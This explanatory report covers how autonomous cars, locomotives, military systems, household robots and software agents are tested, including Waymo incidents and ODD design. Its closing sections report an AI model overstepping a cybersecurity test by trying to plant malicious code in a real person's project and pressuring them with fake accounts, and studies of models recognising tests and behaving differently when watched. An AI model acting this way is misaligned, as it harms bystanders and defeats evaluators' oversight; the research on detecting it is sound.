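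The estimate assumes that observations are independent draws from an unchanging mix of situations, but driving data usually isn't independent. If a car follows a carnival float for ten minutes and records one observation a minute, the float counts as a kind seen ten times, not once, and the estimate comes out too low. Counting the whole encounter as one observation would reduce this error.

How often a situation counts as new also depends on how finely the developer sorts situations. It ranges from almost never, if every approach to a junction counts as the same kind, to always, if the exact position of each raindrop matters. The 3% figure is not a failure rate, because a new kind of situation may be harmless.

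The assumption of an unchanging mix fails when the car moves to a different place. A car might collect its 10,000 observations in an old town without trams, then start work in a city where trams appear at 8% of junctions. At least 8% of what it meets there will be new. If the total variation distance between the two places is 0.10, the 3% can rise to at most 13%, but calculating that distance requires observations from the new city.

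### The mileage argument

A developer can also test a car without specifying the state space, by driving it on real roads, in whatever situations arise, and counting the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a car would have to be driven to demonstrate its safety this way.

Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence that F is no higher than the benchmark, a failure-free run must be long enough that a car at the benchmark rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

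n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, they would have to drive until about 96 people had died. If they caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Less severe outcomes are more common, so measuring them takes far less driving. Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles could be enough for injuries.

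Derek Jones, a software researcher, objected on an engineers' mailing list that a fleet of a hundred cars was arbitrary. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could prove before mass operation, and that a fleet of 100,000 cars would already be in mass operation. He compared the problem to aviation, where regulators can see that most large airliners have been safe but have to decide whether a new type will be.

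The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, and that each mile carries the same independent risk. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, gives several reasons to doubt this. Software updates and changes in the surroundings can invalidate any earlier test. The human death rate varies with many conditions, which gives companies an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark. Independence can also fail, for instance when a power cut disrupts much of a fleet at once.

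Strigini agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that goes beyond what the evidence could support even under ideal conditions is certainly too strong. He would rather ask how much the miles add to the confidence developers already had from their design and other precautions, and he thinks the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. In 1993, he and Bev Littlewood applied this reasoning to the claim that an airliner has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per hour. The flying done before certification added almost nothing to people's earlier confidence.

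### What driverless fleets have driven

Real fleets have since reached these distances. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the 220.6 million it had reported three months earlier. In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put the total above 300 million, according to *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026), from the Chinese news site 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto). Tesla claimed 10 million miles for its robotaxis in December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included driving with a human supervisor.

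Waymo has therefore passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this doesn't settle their question because the figure assumes no deaths. Waymo's comparison with human drivers groups deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes by June. If one death counted against the cars, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Those miles were also driven by many versions of the software. If Waymo updated its cars every week, each version would drive about 4 million miles. A week without deaths would show, at 95% confidence, only that the version's death rate was below about 75 per 100 million miles, roughly 70 times the human benchmark. This calculation is too strict because successive versions have much in common, so miles driven by earlier versions are still some evidence about the current one. The RAND formula doesn't include a way to calculate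 how much weight to give them.

The benchmark doesn't quite fit either. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has no occupant who could be killed, whereas a conventional car always has at least a driver, so Waymo's cars would have fewer deaths per mile even if they drove no better than people do.

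The evidence is much stronger for more common kinds of harm. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the US government and adjusted for where in each city its cars drive.

These results apply to the places where the cars drove. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and California suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service in November 2026. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* describes two of the incidents that led to the suspension. One car drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic. Two incidents are too few to estimate a crash rate, and city streets have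 construction zones too. Still, the regulator could not have predicted from the low injury rate on city streets how the cars would behave on a closed freeway lane.

### Whether anyone can test a representative sample

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, says normal testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system may have to make a decision. Its researchers Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions combine in so many ways that testers can never try "even a representative sample".

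The number of combinations alone doesn't support this claim. A polling company doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country, and a tester doesn't need one for a wider variety of junctions. If a car fails to give way 3.9 times in 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 approaches will usually measure that rate to within about 1.2 per 1,000, whether the approaches come in 32 varieties or 95 trillion.

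Sparrow and colleagues' better argument is that nobody is likely to know the distribution from which to draw the sample. A simulator can't pick junctions at their real frequencies if those frequencies are unknown. Driving on real roads avoids this problem, because the cars meet situations as often as they really occur, but it is slow and works only where the system already operates. A military robot that has never been on a mission has no such record, and its enemies will try to put it in situations its designers didn't expect. The claim is therefore convincing for new systems and for very rare failures, but too strong for a taxi company measuring how often its cars brake too late in a city they already serve.

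One reply is that only a few factors matter in each decision. Whether a car should wait for a van depends mainly on the car's speed, the van's speed and distance, the road's grip and whether anything blocks the view. If each of these five factors had five values, there would be 3,125 combinations, which the imaginary cluster would finish in a fifth of a second. Even when the important factors differ between decisions, testers can cover small groups of factors with far fewer runs than the full list of combinations requires.

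Sparrow and colleagues accept part of this. They say traditional testing works well for systems with few dimensions, such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a simple sensor reading with a threshold. They expect traditional testing to stop working as cars combine more sensors and control more of their own actions.

The reply is right that the task depends on only a few factors, but the software may also depend on others. The colour of a pedestrian's coat shouldn't affect whether a car stops, yet it affected whether Koopman's perception system detected the person. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that a "case" can be as small as a change in one patch of an image, and no short list of factors can capture every such change. The reply is therefore more convincing for software that plans a path from a reliable list of nearby objects than for software that has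 to produce that list from camera images.

Sparrow and colleagues want testers to record what happens inside the software, not just whether it passes, to find out which factors it responds to. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. While the investigation was still under way, they listed several possible explanations, each of which would call for different tests. The car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, misjudged where she was, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left the response to the human driver.

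## Limiting where and when a system may operate

The 95 trillion combinations at a junction came from twenty factors with five values each, and assumed that the car had to handle every one. A developer can instead commit to a smaller set of conditions, written down as the operational design domain (ODD). Ruling out two of the five values for each factor, such as the heaviest rain or the fastest streets, leaves about 3.5 billion combinations. The same hypothetical cluster would run them in 58 hours instead of 181 years.

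### Writing an ODD

ISO's 2023 standard sorts the conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) into three groups. Scenery covers fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions and signs, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light, particles in the air and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other road users and the car's own movement. For each item, the developer states what the ODD includes, excludes or includes only under some condition, such as a lower speed in the rain.

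An ODD for the driverless taxi in the old town might begin like this:

| Group | Limits | How the car could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped streets in the old town, no roadworks | Position on the map, cameras |
| Environmental conditions | Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour, daylight or street lighting, a mobile connection | Rain sensor, light sensor, modem |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, vans, cyclists and pedestrians, own speed up to 40 km/h | Perception software, speedometer |

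This list doesn't mention horses, so the developer also needs a rule for whatever it omits. If the rule allows everything unlisted, the developer is vouching for situations nobody considered. But if it forbids them, the car has to recognise that a horse is outside its ODD, which may be no easier than driving past it safely.

In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins warn that recording every conceivable object in a system's operating environment, down to its colour and texture, produces a huge amount of detail, most of which has no bearing on safety. They would start with a few broad entries and add detail only where a safety analysis shows it is needed. One of their examples is "moisture". Rainfall itself may matter less than water on the ground or drops on a lens, and an analyst can't tell which matters most until the designers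 have chosen the tyres and cameras.

A limit on rainfall alone would not keep a car out of a street that is still flooded an hour after the rain stops. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

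### From conditions to tests

The tester turns a limit into tests by picking values on both sides of it. For the old-town taxi, rainfall of 0, 1.2 and 2.4 millimetres an hour lies inside the ODD, and the car should drive normally. At 2.6 or 15 millimetres an hour, it should detect that it has left the ODD and stop safely. The tester then adds events, such as a van pulling out. The number of combinations to run depends on the coverage required.

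In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) modelled the Munich North shunting yard, where locomotives sort freight wagons, and limited a driverless locomotive to one manoeuvre. It had to leave a dead-end track, pass three sets of points and stop on track 112, in sunshine, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They call such a small domain a *micro-ODD* and propose covering a larger operation with a mosaic of them.

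Schäfer and Cichon represented all possible obstacles, from rabbits to wagons, as cubes, reasoning that a locomotive has to stop for anything in its path. They divided the route into four sections, starting a new one wherever the track layout became more complicated. Across these sections they set up eight arrangements, with and without obstacles on the locomotive's own track and neighbouring tracks. They ran each arrangement seven times in a closed-loop simulation, once with no cube and then with cubes from 0.5 to 3 metres wide, for a total of 56 runs.

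The driving software, an open-source system called KaITrain, had several faults:

- It detected cubes of up to almost 2 metres, but missed larger ones, including those about as big as a freight wagon.
- It stopped for cubes standing clear of its path on a neighbouring track. Its map described 1.5 kilometres of route with only 27 points, so the path it calculated strayed from the real curve.
- When the track was clear, it drove on past its destination, because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

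Schäfer and Cichon didn't run the same tests on a real locomotive. The coarse map and the missing stop function are part of the software, so they would probably cause trouble in a real yard too. Whether a real locomotive would also miss the cubes is less certain, since the misses depend partly on how the simulator models laser reflections.

The 56 runs also left parts of this small domain untested. Cube sizes rose in half-metre steps, and real obstacles include other shapes, such as a hanging cable or a person lying between the rails. Schäfer and Cichon suggest that using generic shapes could avoid having to prove that a list of obstacles is complete. This would work only if a system that detects a cube also detects other objects of similar size, but with KaITrain, detecting small cubes did not guarantee detecting even large cubes.

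### Leaving the domain safely

Osborne and Hawkins think an autonomous system will inevitably find itself outside the domain its designers planned for. It may then have to hand control to a person or carry out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which for a car usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. They also describe an intermediate option, a "reduced" domain in which the system keeps operating under restrictions. For example, a taxi with a failed camera might continue at 20 km/h in dry weather but park if the camera failed in the rain.

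The taxi takes time to detect that conditions have exceeded its limits and to stop. Suppose that during a cloudburst in the old town, rainfall rises from zero by 0.1 millimetres an hour every second. It passes the taxi's limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour after 25 seconds. The software needs another 20 seconds to distinguish the rain from a lorry's spray, and the car then takes 30 seconds to find a space and park. By then the rainfall is 7.5 millimetres an hour, three times the limit.

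To park before the rain passed the limit, the car would have to start 25 seconds before the first drop fell. Without a forecast, it will drive for some time outside its ODD. The developer must therefore test the parking manoeuvre in rain of at least 7.5 millimetres an hour, or set the declared limit well below what the car can handle.

The car also has to detect the change, and a simulation can hide a failure to do so. If the simulator passes the rainfall figure directly to the driving software, the test shows how the car parks but not whether its sensors would have detected the rain.

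Some limits are much easier for a car to check than others. It can stay off a freeway by comparing its position with a map, but to stay out of roadworks it must reliably recognise them in their many forms. In April and May 2026, Waymo's software failed several times to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. The company stopped its freeway service in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to CBS News and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The fixes did not prevent the construction-zone incident in November that helped lead to California's freeway ban.

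The ban also rules out millions of miles without any roadworks, but a car can obey it using only a map.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Three days after the fire, Waymo said in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. The company had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and said they had worked in smaller power cuts.

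Waymo had not prepared for so many requests from its cars at once. According to its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, some traffic signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours (Waymo, 2026). At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

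Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. The total overstates the number of cars stuck at dark traffic signals because, as Waymo points out, some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

About 70 people were available at any given time to help Waymo's whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, a report on a city hearing in March 2026. A small rise in requests can overwhelm such an arrangement. Suppose each of 70 assistants needs 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, few cars wait long. If requests rise by about 15%, to 150 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, each for about two minutes,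 which is long enough to block a junction.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. First responders moved at least four cars themselves, but Waymo knew of only two. The agency thinks its records miss many incidents, though it says it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

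Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reported that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from their base, while Waymo blamed the volume of requests in its filing. The difference matters because more staff would shorten a backlog but would not help if the network failed. Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure".

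Waymo's description of the evening as a "novel challenge" is fair as to its scale, but long power cuts are foreseeable in a city that plans for earthquakes. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without an effective response.

Waymo's account doesn't suggest that its cars had left their ODD. Each car was on a city street, at a kind of junction it was designed to cross. The difference was the number of other cars requesting help, which is not a property of any one car's surroundings. If the simulated assistant always answered promptly, a tester could have simulated a dark junction thousands of times without seeing the failure.

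The power cut also raised the question of what counts as a safe state. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has long wanted the industry's standard on levels of automation to set minimum requirements for one. He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car should arguably lose its level 4 classification if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. A level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help. Stopping is usually the safest choice for a single car that cannot work out what to do, but hundreds of stopped cars can block ambulances.

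Waymo afterwards began alerting staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and let them mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that Waymo told the hearing it had increased training for hotline staff and set up a system for prioritising problems. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars, or when it would increase capacity.

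Marking a blackout helps with the next power cut, but not with every event that stops many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

### Expanding to new places

Developers usually start with a small operational design domain (ODD) and enlarge it. Waymo operates in 15 American cities and prepares for new ones with closed-course trials, followed by phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Evidence gathered in the old ODD may not all apply to the larger one.

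Moving a system to a new place can change its failure rate even if it meets no new conditions there. The car in the rainy town failed to give way 3.9 times in 1,000 approaches, with 80% of approaches in dry weather, 15% in light rain and 5% in heavy rain. Suppose that its ODD allows all three kinds of weather, and that the developer sends it to a town where the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. If it performs as before in each kind of weather, its failure rate rises by two-thirds, to 6.5 per 1,000, with no change to the ODD.

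CPUC has asked companies whether they should file a new attestation when they change an ODD in a way that affects passenger safety. The existing attestation requirement is meant to ensure that a fleet gains on-road experience in California before it carries passengers. Waymo opposed extending the requirement, arguing that it makes sense for newcomers but not for "expansions and other incremental modifications" by companies that already have this experience.

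Waymo has a point, because a car that reliably detects cyclists in one city will probably detect most of them in the next. Its argument is weaker for freeways, which CPUC gave as an example of a change that might require a new attestation. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after years of city driving, and had to stop six months later because of construction zones. The incidents behind the recall took place in April and May, so a 30-day requirement might not have revealed the problem either, and evidence from a new domain has to keep accumulating after launch.

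### What a declared limit achieves

An ODD makes a safety claim checkable only if the developer defines it independently of the results. Osborne and Hawkins collected six competing definitions of the term, including the set of conditions in which a system is designed to function and the domain in which a vehicle can operate safely. Under the second definition, a developer could respond to any crash by saying that the car was outside its ODD, so no test could contradict the claim that it is safe inside. Under the first, the developer commits to the conditions in advance, so the claim fails if the old-town taxi hits a van on a dry street at 30 km/h.

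Limiting where and when a system may operate helps only if a developer can name a useful limit, which isn't possible for every autonomous system. A useful limit removes a great deal of testing, but infinitely many conditions remain because conditions vary continuously within it. The 58 hours of simulation described at the start of this section covered three values for each of the twenty factors. Testing six values of each within the same limits would take about 7,000 years.

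## Systems with no practical limit on where they act

A developer could write an operational design domain (ODD) for a robot that does "any household task", but it would exclude almost nothing and barely reduce the testing needed. Such a robot is an *open-ended system*, one whose possible operating situations nobody can list in advance. It still has some limits, such as how far its arm reaches. Cars, naval vessels and software agents have different limits, which affect how much a tester can learn from a simulation.

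| System | What still limits it | What decides the situations it meets | Records of how often they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car meant to drive anywhere | Roads, traffic rules, a few basic controls | Traffic, weather, road layout | Traffic counts, crash records |
| Military or naval system | Speed, range, sensors, rules of engagement | Partly an opponent | Few, and an opponent can make them obsolete |
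| General-purpose household robot | Reach, strength, the walls of the home | The household and its requests | Almost none |
| Software agent | Its permissions and connections | Users, live services, other people | Logs of earlier systems, if any |

### A car for every road

A level 5 car is one that could drive anywhere a person can, so its developer can't reduce the number of combinations to test by leaving out snow or freeways.

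WMG at the University of Warwick divides the safety argument for an automated vehicle into two parts. A system safety case argues that the vehicle is safe within its operational design domain, and stays the same until the vehicle changes. An operational safety case argues that the vehicle is safe in one particular place, so each deployment needs a new one. A taxi company entering 15 cities can write one for each, but a company selling a car to drive anywhere can't write one for every town. It would have to show that no town differs from the tested ones in a way that affects safety.

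Even so, driverless cars are the easiest of the four cases to simulate. *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) reduces a car's options to accelerating, braking and steering. Highway engineers also use standard signs and markings so that people can drive on unfamiliar roads. Because people already drive almost everywhere, a developer can measure, for example, how often vans pull out in Leeds before sending a driverless car there.

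### Opponents at sea and on land

A military system may also be able to switch on a fire-control radar or release a weapon. Coley and colleagues note that testers have to judge such actions against the mission, the rules of engagement and international law. The standard for a pass can also differ between peacetime and conflict. In peacetime, an uncrewed boat should obey the collision regulations like any other vessel. In a conflict, its operator may dim its lights to avoid detection, or have it follow the regulations less strictly so that an opponent can't stop it just by getting in its way.

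Thales, a defence company, was using simulated encounters with other ships to build evidence that its uncrewed vessels complied with the regulations. A vessel must also respond safely when another ship breaks the rules, which is hard to stage at sea. In a simulator, someone has to decide how the other ships break the rules, and how often.

Those choices are harder still if the other ship is hostile. Suppose that a patrol boat fails half the time when a small craft approaches out of the sun while the boat's radar is jammed. If that situation arises by chance once in 100,000 encounters, it adds only 0.000005 to the failure rate. But an opponent who discovers the weakness can create the situation every time, which raises the failure rate to one in two. The relevant measure of risk is then the largest f(x) that the opponent can find and bring about, rather than the average over all situations,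 Σ p(x) f(x).

A set of tests that matched past encounters perfectly would therefore miss the danger. Testers learn little about a taxi's overall failure rate by searching for faults. Against a capable opponent, however, the worst fault they find may be the best available guide to that rate.

The opponent also keeps learning. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) want testers to compare how quickly opponents can find a weakness with how quickly the developer can respond. Suppose an opponent needs 30 days to find each new weakness and the developer needs 10 days to fix it. If the search starts again after every fix, the system is exposed for 10 days in every 40, or a quarter of the time. If fixes take 60 days, it is exposed for two-thirds of the time.

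Porter and colleagues say that some systems are too dangerous to test live but too difficult to simulate credibly. They propose treating these like junior doctors, who start with low-risk work under supervision. A military robot might only carry supplies at first, while its software records what it would have done with more dangerous capabilities. If the records look good, its operators give it more to do and supervise it less.

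Having a robot record when it would have fired, without firing, gives testers real situations at their real frequencies. But as with replayed camera footage, testers don't learn how the people around the robot would have reacted to a shot.

### Robots in the home

*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes the ODD as a useful idea for cars because roads are relatively structured. Homes vary in ways that are not standardised as lane widths can be, such as where objects are kept. The paper calls for researchers to adapt the idea to such places.

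Researchers have made more progress with short, named tasks. They typically run several *policies* (trained programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements) both in simulation and on real robot arms, then calculate the correlation r between the two sets of success rates. An r of 1 means that the two rates rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

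*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results for picking up objects with 752 real trials from RoboArena, a shared collection of robot tests, and found a correlation of 0.96. It had fewer real trials for opening and closing things, and those results were less certain.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested five policies on picking up partly hidden objects, with 1,000 simulated trials for each policy and 295 real trials in total. With this clutter, the correlation between simulated and real results fell to 0.79. If each policy counts as one data point, the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.99, so it shows very little by itself. The ranking is better evidence, because the simulator put all five policies in the right order, which a random ordering would do only once in 120 attempts on average.

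*X2Real* (2026) rebuilt a real test booth in simulation, matching its lights, objects and robot by hand. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.96 for general tasks, but 0.74 once three tasks that needed precise movements were included. In one of these, involving a bowl and a spoon, the robot succeeded in every real trial and 80% of simulated ones, but the way it succeeded in simulation differed from the way it did in reality.

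A high correlation also doesn't show that the simulated rates are correct. If three robots damage something in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated trials, and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the simulator underestimates the rate of damage tenfold. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies on clutter and cabinet tasks, in 12 matched set-ups with 30 simulated and 30 real trials each. The correlation was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a safety violation. The paper nevertheless concluded that simulation predicts which policy is safer, "but not how unsafe it is".

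These results can help a developer choose between two robots for a known task. They don't show that either robot is safe in a home, where people will ask for tasks nobody tested and the robot's own mistakes will change the situation it faces next.

### What a sandbox leaves out

A *software agent* is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. If it has internet access, its environment includes almost all online services and the people who use them. Testers usually limit that environment by giving the agent copies of websites or a *sandbox*, a computer environment closed off from the outside world.

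Suppose that a user asks an agent to book a flight. A tester might copy an airline's website and check whether the agent books the right seat. Three things are missing from this test:

- **Live services.** The copy keeps the layout and prices of the day it was made. The real site might change its layout, log the agent out or fail after taking payment.
- **Other people.** Nobody answers the copied site's customer-service messages, except perhaps a script. A real employee can misunderstand the agent, be deceived by it or try to deceive it.
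- **Lasting consequences.** The tester resets the copy after each run. If the agent books twice on the real site, it spends real money and takes a seat that somebody else wanted.

The last two gaps are hard to close because a test with real people and real consequences can hurt someone. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentGym2* that most tests of agents use simplified, idealised settings. They built tasks from the demands of real work, and even leading models struggled. Harder tasks can reveal a lack of skill, but not what an agent would do to a bystander.

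In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, accidentally discovered that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had acted outside a cybersecurity challenge meant to test its skills. The model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

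Mythos 5 incorrectly stated that its target was simulated when it was real. In later experiments, it often gave poor reasons for this conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too.

AISI investigated the incident entirely in simulation, using another AI system to invent the outside services' responses. AISI resumed Mythos 5's task just before the attack, after adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it still attacked in every run they observed, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. Even with an added section telling it not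 to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

### When a system can recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell a test from real use. It can make a test misleading even if the task is identical to a real one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. If it acts as usual in the rest, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2%, however many tests are run.

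Tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. Although a model may behave better than usual when it thinks it is being observed, it may behave worse when it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well nine leading models could tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

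Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material and a different method. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked badly on another. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

Some of this may reflect cues other than the test itself. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, and they adjusted for it. Their scores also measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers that it might be in one while working.

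Reading what a model writes won't settle that question either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found in each a signal that distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that it had noticed a test. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

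AISI ran into the same difficulty when it tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates for the other six ranged from 0% to 8%, and Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, had rates of 0.3% and 0%.

These newer Anthropic models may be better behaved, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to mention that their conduct might be under test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, and it might have acted differently with real ones.

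### Whether more realistic tests change behaviour

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, worked with tests in which one AI model invents the situation and plays its users and tools. They had this model draft several versions of each step and revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. They showed the tested model a finished test alongside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time.

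| Model under test | Chose the ordinary test | Chose the revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised tests were still easy to recognise as tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues also started tests with the opening requests of 50 real coding sessions, so that each test had the same task as a real session. With either technique alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked the real session more than 80% of the time.

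In the more realistic tests, measured misconduct rose in three of the four models and fell in GPT-5.5. The added realism made the tests harder to recognise, but it also changed the situations. In the ordinary tests, much of GPT-5.5's misconduct was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, after blunt provocation. The realistic versions contained less of that provocation. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused openly harmful requests but was more likely to go along with harm hidden in routine work. The experiment therefore shows that realism affects the result, but not how much of the effect comes from models failing to notice a test.

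*Value Leakage* (2026) isolates awareness better because it kept the task the same and added only a note calling it an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all the models. But being told about a test isn't the same as suspecting one, and other experiments had different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which changing models' awareness shifted their behaviour in different directions. In another experiment, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models.

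A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount from every score. The correction could be large for one model and close to zero for another, or have the opposite sign.

### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

As with driving, errors can come from the mix of tests or from the simulator. A developer can measure how often each driving situation occurs, but for an agent that accepts any request, those frequencies may not exist until people start using it, and they will change as people discover what the agent can do.

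Even the unit for measuring failure rates is unclear. A car's failures can be counted per mile, but an agent's task may take ten seconds or three days, so one harmful act per 10,000 tasks means something very different depending on how long the tasks are.

Testers sometimes use a substitute for data on how often conditions occur in practice. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes drawing objects at random from a set for paired real and simulated trials, and testing the rest only in simulation. This gives every object a known chance of selection, but a household doesn't use every object equally often. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of software agents, has an AI model rate each unexpected condition from 1 to 5 for whether it could arise in practice, and separately for how faithfully the test reproduces it. A well-documented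 fault can score 5 for plausibility even if it happens once in ten years.

Chatbots are an exception because their developers have records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. A summary of the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, describes a trial with GPT-5.4. When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Tests built from deliberately challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

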